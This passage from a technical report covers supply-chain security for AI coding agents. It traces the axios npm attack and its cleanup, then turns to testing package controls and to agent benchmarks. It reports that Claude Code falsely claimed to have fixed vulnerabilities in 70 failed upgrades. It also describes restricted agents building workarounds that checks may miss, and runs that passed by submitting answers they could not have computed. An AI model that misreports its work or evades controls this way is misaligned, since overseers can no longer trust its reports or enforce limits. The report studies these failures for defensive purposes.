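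Caches can reintroduce the package even after a correct revert. Microsoft's *Axios npm Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), written for customers of its Azure Pipelines build service, lists package-manager caches, workspace caches and container layers as places where a bad version can persist. It advises customers to replace every artifact from an affected build, including container images and published packages. If the package was malicious, the registry proxy's saved copy also has to be deleted.

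### The axios attack and the response to it

Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean state group. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how it began. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote access to his machine and his npm credentials.

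The right-hand column below shows what a team whose agents use axios could usefully have done at each point.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes a harmless `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.0 to give the package a history | None needed |
| 30 March, 23:59 | Version 4.2.1 adds the malicious install script | None yet; nothing popular depends on it |
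| 31 March, 00:21 | axios 1.14.1 appears | A waiting period or disabled install scripts would already protect agents |
| 01:00 | axios 0.30.4 appears | The same |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes deprecating both releases and contacts npm | Block both versions and stop sessions that installed them |
| 02:19 and 02:32 | Kurmi reports the attack on GitHub; the attacker deletes both reports | Follow sources outside the project too |
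| 03:00 | Kurmi's third report stays up | Search lockfiles and build logs |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios releases | Clear caches and the registry proxy |
| 1 April | Microsoft publishes recovery advice | Finish rebuilding machines and replacing credentials |
| 10 April | A new advisory covers the versions that teams went back to | Upgrade to a fixed release |

Accounts differ on when the exposure ended. The maintainer and Kurmi put the removal at 03:15, while Datadog Security Labs put it at about 03:40. A team searching its logs should use the later time, and extend the search past it if the team runs a proxy that could have saved a copy.

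The install script made the search harder by hiding itself. In Kurmi's test, it contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the start of `npm install`. It then deleted itself and replaced its manifest with a clean one that gave the version as 4.2.0. A developer who ran `npm list` to look for 4.2.1 would have found the harmless number, and `npm audit` reported nothing. Kurmi recommends searching for the folder instead:

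```bash
find ~ -type d -name "plain-crypto-js" -path "*/node_modules/*"
```

Kurmi treats the folder's existence as proof that the script ran, which is right unless install scripts were disabled. A missing folder is weaker evidence that the script did not run, because an agent may have deleted the folder during a later reinstall. Build logs and old lockfiles, including those in closed pull requests, are better evidence. Teams could also search their network logs for the attacker's address.

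Advice on cleaning an infected machine varied. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommended returning it to a known safe state, and then listed downgrading axios, deleting the `plain-crypto-js` folder and replacing exposed credentials. A reader could take this to mean that deleting the folder makes the machine safe. On Windows it didn't, because the malware had added a startup entry outside the project that downloaded it again at every login. Kurmi advises against cleaning such a machine at all and gives four steps:

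1. Disconnect the machine from the network.
2. List every credential on it, including SSH keys, cloud keys, `.env` files and browser sessions.
3. Erase it and reinstall from a known good state.
4. Replace the credentials from a different, clean machine, and check access logs for misuse.

Replacing publishing tokens and production keys shouldn't wait for the third step, since someone can do it from another machine straight away. Disposable build machines don't need erasing because they disappear after each job, but any secrets the job could read still need replacing.

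Bugs kept the malware from working fully as intended. Datadog found that on Linux it sent the attacker a list of folders, then crashed in containers and most automated builds. On Windows, it installed the startup entry but never began taking commands. These bugs probably spared many teams, including those with agents in containers, but nobody could have relied on them at the time, and the attacker could have served a corrected version at the next Windows login.

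The security company NVISO found the releases mainly on its customers' developer workstations and in Docker containers (*The Axios npm supply chain incident*). Coding agents run in both places, but none of these accounts includes a count of installs by agents.

### How OpenAI reversed a released product

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) shows that recovery can extend to credentials a package could have reached. An automated workflow that signed the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's, and anyone who stole that certificate could have used it to make malware look genuine.

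OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably hadn't obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. It also rebuilt ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, hired an outside forensics firm, and checked that nobody had used the old certificate to get Apple's approval for unexpected software.

OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate because revocation might have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it stopped Apple's approval of new software under that certificate and gave users until 8 May to update. Few teams would think to plan for such a delay, and it was reasonable only because the interim block limited what a thief could do. OpenAI says it found no evidence of altered software or stolen user data.

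OpenAI named two causes. The workflow referred to a GitHub action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no waiting period for new packages.

### When to upgrade instead of reverting

On 31 March, downgrading Axios was clearly right, because no newer clean release existed and versions 1.14.0 and 0.30.3 did not contain the malware. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* told users to downgrade to one of those versions, as did the advice from Microsoft and CISA.

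That advice was out of date ten days later. OSV's *GHSA-fvcv-3m26-pcqx* (2026), published on 10 April, describes a flaw in every axios version before 1.15.0, or before 0.31.0 in the older line, including both recommended versions. The flaw has a severity score of 4.8, and an attacker could use it to insert extra content into a program's outgoing requests only with the help of a separate flaw in another library. Running 1.14.0 was still far better than running malware, but CISA's alert of 20 April still recommended 1.14.0 and 0.30.3 although fixed releases had already been named.

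Microsoft suggested three emergency settings: an exact axios version in `package.json`, an `overrides` entry for transitive copies, and a rule to stop Dependabot from proposing axios updates. Together these would hold a project on 1.14.0 until someone removed them. Each one needs an owner and an expiry date, such as the day the next clean release passes the waiting period.

Tools that expect a fix to have a higher version number can also fail on malware. GitLab lists 1.14.0 and 0.30.3 as the fixed versions for the malicious 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, so a script that looks only for newer releases would find no fix.

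Before reverting, a team should run the version it plans to restore through the same checks as a new package.

| Situation | Better direction |
|---|---|
| The new release is malicious and the previous one is clean | Back, with a temporary pin |
| The flaw is also in the previous release | Forward to the fixed release |
| The agent's change had itself removed a vulnerability | Forward; repair whatever the change broke |
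| The new version has converted stored data to a format the old one can't read | Forward, unless the team can also restore the data |
| The previous package is abandoned | Forward, or to another package |

For example, if an agent upgrades requests from 2.30.0 to 2.33.0 and something breaks, a revert would restore three known flaws, so the merge check would block it. If the fault has taken down a service, the security team may allow the revert for a day or two while someone repairs the code.

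### Snapshots that undo a failed install

Instead of working out what an install changed, a team can save the agent's files beforehand and restore the copy if something goes wrong. Yan built a sandbox that does this automatically. It sorts commands into three groups:

- Commands that only read, such as `git status`, run without a snapshot.
- Destructive commands, such as one that erases the disk, never run.
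- Everything else, including `pip install`, runs after the sandbox has copied the project folder.

If a command in the last group exits with an error, the sandbox restores the copy. If the command succeeds, the sandbox deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

Yan tested the sandbox in ten scenarios on a 250 MB Python project. Half were ordinary, and half involved syntax errors, destructive commands or dependency conflicts. The sandbox handled all 20 attempts correctly in each of four categories: reading, blocking, restoring and keeping a valid change. With no failures in 20 attempts, the true failure rate in a category could still be as high as 14%, and Yan designed the scenarios.

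A `pip install` took an average of 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan describes the extra 1.82 seconds as a 14.5% overhead, but it is 39% of the time without the sandbox. Copying the folder takes most of the extra time, so the delay would probably be longer for a larger project.

Yan's sandbox is useful when an install fails halfway and leaves a broken environment, but it would not have helped against the axios attack. The malicious script suppressed its errors, so `npm install` reported success, and the sandbox would have deleted the clean copy at that point. On Linux, the malware also saved itself in `/tmp`, outside the project folder. A team that uses snapshots should therefore make sure they cover the whole sandbox and keep them at least until the pull request has passed its checks.

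Newer systems deal with some of these limits. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and the memory of running programs in a single snapshot, which it can restore within milliseconds. Restoring the snapshot should therefore remove any background program that started after it was taken, as long as the program stayed inside the sandbox.

Restoring a snapshot cannot retrieve data that has already been sent off the machine. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, agents also change databases, web applications and cloud services. Yan proposes pairing each outside action with one that reverses it, such as shutting down a cloud server the agent started. This would work for some actions, but the theft of a password cannot be reversed, so the password has to be replaced.

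### Giving the repair to a coding agent

Since April 2026, GitHub users have been able to assign a vulnerability alert to a coding agent. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* explains that the agent reads the advisory, examines how the project uses the package and opens a draft pull request. The agent also tries to fix any tests the update breaks. A user can assign the same alert to Copilot, Claude and Codex, and each opens its own draft. The feature requires GitHub Code Security and a Copilot plan that includes coding agents.

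Dependabot can already propose the nearest fixed version, so agents are most useful when an upgrade requires changes to the project's own code. They can also downgrade a package when its latest release is malicious.

GitHub warns that the draft fixes may be incomplete or cause new problems, but gives no success rate. Singla and colleagues found that agents' pull requests introduced slightly more vulnerabilities than they removed, but that result covers changes of every kind, not specifically those where an agent was asked to fix a particular alert. Until someone publishes a proper test of these draft fixes, a team should treat them as unproven.

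A reviewer can check for the most likely faults fairly quickly by confirming that the lockfile contains no remaining copy of the vulnerable version and that a new scan finds no additional flaws. The reviewer should also closely read any change to the tests. Three drafts that agree are not much better evidence than one if all three agents relied on the same incomplete tests.

An agent responding to a malware alert could run the malicious script again if it installs the project to reproduce the problem, so it should work with install scripts disabled and no credentials. Once someone merges the package downgrade, GitHub will normally close the alert, even if the stolen credentials still work, so the security team should keep its own record of the incident open until it has replaced every exposed credential and rebuilt the affected machines.

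## Testing whether the controls work and what they cost

A mistyped path can disable a hook without any visible error, and a merge check doesn't block anything unless it is mandatory. A team can find these mistakes by requesting packages that the controls should refuse and ordinary ones that they should allow. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the policy, the harness or the package manager.

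### Choosing test packages

Each test package should have only one fault. `pycrypto` would be a poor test of Acme's maintenance check because it is also on the forbidden list and has known vulnerabilities, so a refusal wouldn't show which rule caused it. Acme refuses any direct dependency that is not on its approved list, so it needs a test copy of the policy that approves the faulty packages by name.

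Teams can test these controls without real malware. Veracode's *Create and test a firewall* warns against using it and offers harmless demo packages that Veracode's product treats as malicious. The security company Aikido has a similar npm package, `safe-chain-test`. Other products may not recognise these names. A team with its own script can instead create an empty package and add the package's name to the script's local copy of the malware records.

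The empty test package belongs in a private registry, because malware detectors can mistake test packages on a public registry for malware. The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) wrongly flagged 31 packages on PyPI, 25 of which were test demos that users had uploaded.

A script should send most of the test requests, because an agent might decline to install a suspicious package, and then the hook would never receive the command. One live session is then enough to confirm that the harness calls the hook. The team also has to test each layer separately. If the hook blocks every bad request, the registry proxy goes untested, so someone should run the same installs from a plain terminal on the agent's machine to bypass the hook.

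*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) describes a useful routine for testing restricted sandboxes. Before each agent starts, a program tries forbidden operations, then tries to get around the restrictions, for example through a nested shell or a direct connection to an IP address. It also checks that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start another. A team could run a shorter version before each session.

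### Expected results

| Test | Request | Expected result | Reason and details in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | `requests==2.30.0` | Refusal that recommends 2.33.0 | `vulnerable`; the identifier of every matching advisory |
| Malicious package | The empty package on the local malware list | Refusal and an alert to the security team | `malware`; the malware record and alert number |
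| Invented name | A random name, new for each test | Refusal that asks for a real package | `not-found`; the registry's 404 response |
| Unmaintained package | A package of the team's own, marked as deprecated | Refusal that names a replacement | `unmaintained`; the deprecation notice |
| Incompatible licence | `unidecode`, which has a GPL licence | Refusal that explains how to file a request | `licence`; the licence found and the rule it broke |
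| Ordinary package | `python-dateutil` | Installation, along with `six` | `allowed`; both versions and hashes |
| Recent release | `boto3`, which has new releases most working days | Installation of the newest release that is at least seven days old | `allowed`; the releases skipped because of their age |
| Advisory service offline | A package new to the project | A hold until the service returns | `lookup-failed`; the service and the error |

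Each log entry should also include the time, the agent's session, the layer that acted and the version of the policy. The reason for a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself, because if the log gives `not-approved` for requests 2.30.0, the vulnerability check may not have run.

The team should run each test for a forbidden release in two ways when it uses a registry proxy. According to Varnish Software's *Enforcement by package type*, its proxy removes forbidden versions from the list that the package manager reads, and returns error 403 if a client requests one directly. An install command with no version should therefore succeed with a permitted release, while a direct download of the forbidden file should fail. The team should run both tests in every ecosystem its agents use, because the proxy enforces rules for only nine package types and a rule for any other type has no effect.

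### Rehearsing a reversal

For the rehearsal, the team needs a harmless package that writes a marker file outside the project folder when the tests import it, and a decoy access token that gives access to nothing of value. Someone merges the package into a copy of the repository, builds the product and then adds the package to the local malware list.

| Stage | Expected result | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
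| Detection | The next scan finds the package in the lockfile | Time, lockfile and malware record |
| Containment | The agent's container stops and the decoy token no longer works | Who disabled the token, and when |
| Removal | No copy remains in the project, caches, container images or registry proxy | Each place searched and the result |
| Recovery | A new machine has no marker file, and the rebuilt product passes its tests | The new machine's identifier and the product's hash |
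| Final scan | The scanner finds no malware and no new vulnerabilities | Time and advisory database version |

Reverting the commit alone fails the rehearsal, because the marker file and the working token remain.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Blocked before installation | Planted violations refused before any package code could run, divided by all planted violations |
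| Found only at merge | Planted violations that the merge check was the first to catch, divided by all planted violations |
| False refusals | Acceptable packages refused, divided by all acceptable packages requested |
| Time to approve an exception | From the agent's request to a person's decision |
| Time to remove a bad package | From the first alert to the removal of the last copy |
| Tasks completed | Tasks that pass an independent check, divided by all tasks attempted |

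Suppose Acme plants 50 violations. The hook and proxy block 41 (82%) before installation, the merge check finds another six (12%), and three get through, a miss rate of 6%. Logs from ordinary work don't include the violations that get through, so the same controls would appear to block 41 of 47, or 87%, before installation.

False refusals have two causes. A check can apply its rule wrongly, for example by misreading a version number, and someone then has to correct the code. It can also apply a bad rule correctly, in which case the rule has to change. For example, the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested chose an old Kotlin release that works with Java 7, a sensible choice that a rule requiring the latest release would have refused. An approved list normally refuses an unlisted package until a reviewer approves it, so that first refusal is not an error, and the approval time measures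 the delay it causes.

For both times, the team should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, because the median could be 20 minutes even if some requests waited all weekend.

### Why a small error rate can dominate the alerts

Suppose Acme's agents request 10,000 packages, of which one in 2,000 is malicious. Suppose also that the malware check catches every malicious package and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others, the same rate at which Bagmar and Saraf's hook flagged popular packages.

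- Correct refusals: 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5
- False refusals: 9,995 × 0.005 = about 50
- Share of refusals that are correct: 5 ÷ 55 = 9%

Ten out of eleven refusals are wrong, although the check makes the right decision about 99.5% of harmless packages. The general formula is:

```text
share correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

Here `p` is the share of packages that are bad, `d` is the share of bad packages the check catches, and `f` is the share of good packages it refuses. When `p` is tiny, the share of refusals that are correct depends mostly on `f`. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Acme's check already catches every bad package, so only lowering `f` can improve the result. If `f` were 0.05%, about half of the refusals would be correct.

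The same error rate matters much less when the problem is common. In the data from Singla and colleagues, 2.46% of the versions that agents chose were vulnerable, or 246 in 10,000. A check that caught all 246 but wrongly refused 0.5% of the other versions would make about 49 false refusals, and 83% of its refusals would be correct. Across both checks, 72% of refusals would be correct. Acme should measure each rule separately because the combined figure hides how poor the malware alerts are.

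Malware detectors show the same effect. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) tested a detector on 923,638 new npm and PyPI releases. The detector flagged 5,976, of which the researchers confirmed 1,482 as malicious. So 75% of its alerts were false, even though it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless releases, assuming the releases it didn't flag were harmless. The paper gives "false positive" rates of 81.5% for PyPI and 64.2% for npm because it divides by the number of alerts, not the number of harmless releases. A team comparing products should ask which calculation each vendor used.

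The false alarm rate people can tolerate also depends on how many packages they screen. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, set a detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised an average of 2.18 false alarms. For the 1,596 packages that one large company used, they set the rate to 10% and got only 1.24 false alarms a day. PyPI's malware scanning pilot, which began in 2020, ended after two years because it produced too many false alarms.

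Making a detector less sensitive can cause it to miss many attacks. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), Packj produced 6,243 false alarms, while GENIE, which flags packages more cautiously, detected only 14.77% of attacks that abused install scripts.

A small test can't establish a low error rate. *Preflight* (2026), which presents a tool that monitors packages as they run, reports no false alarms on 100 ordinary PyPI packages. The true rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 300 false refusals in 10,000 requests. A team can get a better estimate with little effort by running its checks on every package in its existing lockfiles.

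### DepDec-Bench

Acceptance tests show whether the controls work, but not whether an agent makes good choices. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark for this, DepDec-Bench, in the same paper as their counts of vulnerable versions. The paper, revised in January 2026, reports no agent scores, and nobody seems to have published any since.

In each task, the agent receives a repository fixed at one point in time and produces a patch. There are four families of tasks:

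| Family | Situation | Good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse-available | The project already has a suitable package | Use that package |
| Justified-add | The task needs something the project lacks | Add a permitted package and version |
| Avoid-unnecessary | A new package would work, but the project doesn't need it | Use the standard library or existing code |
| Policy-safe selection | The task requires a version change | Choose a permitted version with no known vulnerability |

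Each task has two tracks. The prompt includes the dependency policy in one track and omits it in the other, which scores the agent against the benchmark's own rules. In one task, the agent has to repair code that verifies digital signatures. It passes if it uses a permitted library such as `cryptography`, and fails if it writes its own cryptographic code. Comparing the tracks would show whether an agent needs explicit rules to choose well.

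The benchmark would run the project's tests and also measure:

- whether the agent reused an existing package, with credit only if the program actually loads it
- whether it added a package unnecessarily
- whether its choices followed the lists of permitted and forbidden packages
- whether it chose a version with a vulnerability known on the task's reference date
- how large an upgrade would be necessary to repair a bad choice

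Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the repository already contains a suitable package. This would test whether an agent looks at the project before choosing a package.

They acknowledge that many dependency decisions have no single right answer, so some scores will depend on the preferences built into the benchmark. The design also has no separate measures for licences or abandoned packages. Because it scores the final patch, it could miss an agent that installed malware and then removed it.

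### Checking whether a repair worked

A newer benchmark, *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026), covers one part of the problem and does have scores. It tested agents on 307 upgrades of vulnerable packages in 43 repositories. An upgrade passed if, in a fresh container, the dependencies resolved, a new scan no longer found the targeted vulnerabilities, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed.

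Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 59.6% of the upgrades on its own and 77.5% when given a scan and a recommended version from the security company Snyk. Snyk's own agent, which used the same model, passed 90.2%. If the grading had left out the vulnerability scan and relied only on builds and tests, all three would have scored between 92.8% and 93.8%, hiding almost all of the difference.

The researchers work for Snyk and used Snyk's scanner to determine which repairs counted, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The results for Claude Code on its own are still a good reason not to accept an agent's account of its work. The vulnerability remained in 107 of its 124 failures, and in 70 of those Claude Code claimed to have fixed it.

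### What security restrictions cost agents

Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how security restrictions affect ordinary tasks. They ran 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing benchmark. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels.

At the first level, the agents had administrator access (root), an open network and a writable filesystem. The second level removed only root access. The strictest level also limited the network to 205 listed addresses and address patterns, made most system folders read-only and blocked other ways of gaining extra privileges. The agents received no explanation of these limits and encountered them as ordinary system errors.

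The strictest policy lowered every pair's task completion rate by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points and raised its running cost by between 16.0% and 167.3%.

| Model and harness | Success without limits | Success under the strictest policy | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21.4% |
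| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16.0% |

Some of the loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. Six required writing to a read-only folder, and one needed a file from a blocked website. The researchers showed that the other 82 remained solvable, 50 with the benchmark's original solution and 32 with one they wrote. On those 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

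Agents rarely gave up. In most of the additional failures, they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. When the researchers read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, they attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code. Package controls may lead to similar workarounds, since an agent that can't install a library may rebuild it in a way the checks don't detect. A refusal that names an approved alternative might prevent some of that work, but Boundary-Bench didn't test such messages.

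The scoring caused some errors in the results. On one task, the strictest policy appeared to reduce success to zero because the test checked for a program only in its usual location. After the researchers corrected the test, success was 80.6%. On another task, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, although the agent could not have downloaded the data needed to calculate it. A team should examine a sample of both failures and successes before attributing the results to its policy.

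### The unknown cost of package restrictions

Boundary-Bench can't show the drawbacks of package restrictions. Its strictest policy changed network, file and privilege limits together, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them. The policy also allowed network access to npm, PyPI and crates.io (the Rust registry), so the agents could still install any package from them.

Averaged across the 12 pairs, success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% under the middle policy, which removed only root access, and to 59.4% under the strictest policy. Losing root access therefore seems to explain most of the drop. But read-only folders block many of the same operations, so the order in which the researchers added the limits probably affects this comparison.

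To measure how its package rules affect an agent's work, a team can run each of 30 past tasks three times with the rules and three times without them, keeping the model, harness, network and file permissions the same. The runs without package rules should use a disposable container with no credentials. The team should compare completion, running cost and time, including the time people spend on exceptions. With 90 runs on each side and a success rate near 70%, a difference in success rate of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

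A cheaper first step is to replay known solutions under the new policy without an agent. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 where it still did. A team can replay its existing build scripts and recently merged changes in the same way. Any failures will show which packages it needs to approve, or which rules to change, before agents start work under the policy.
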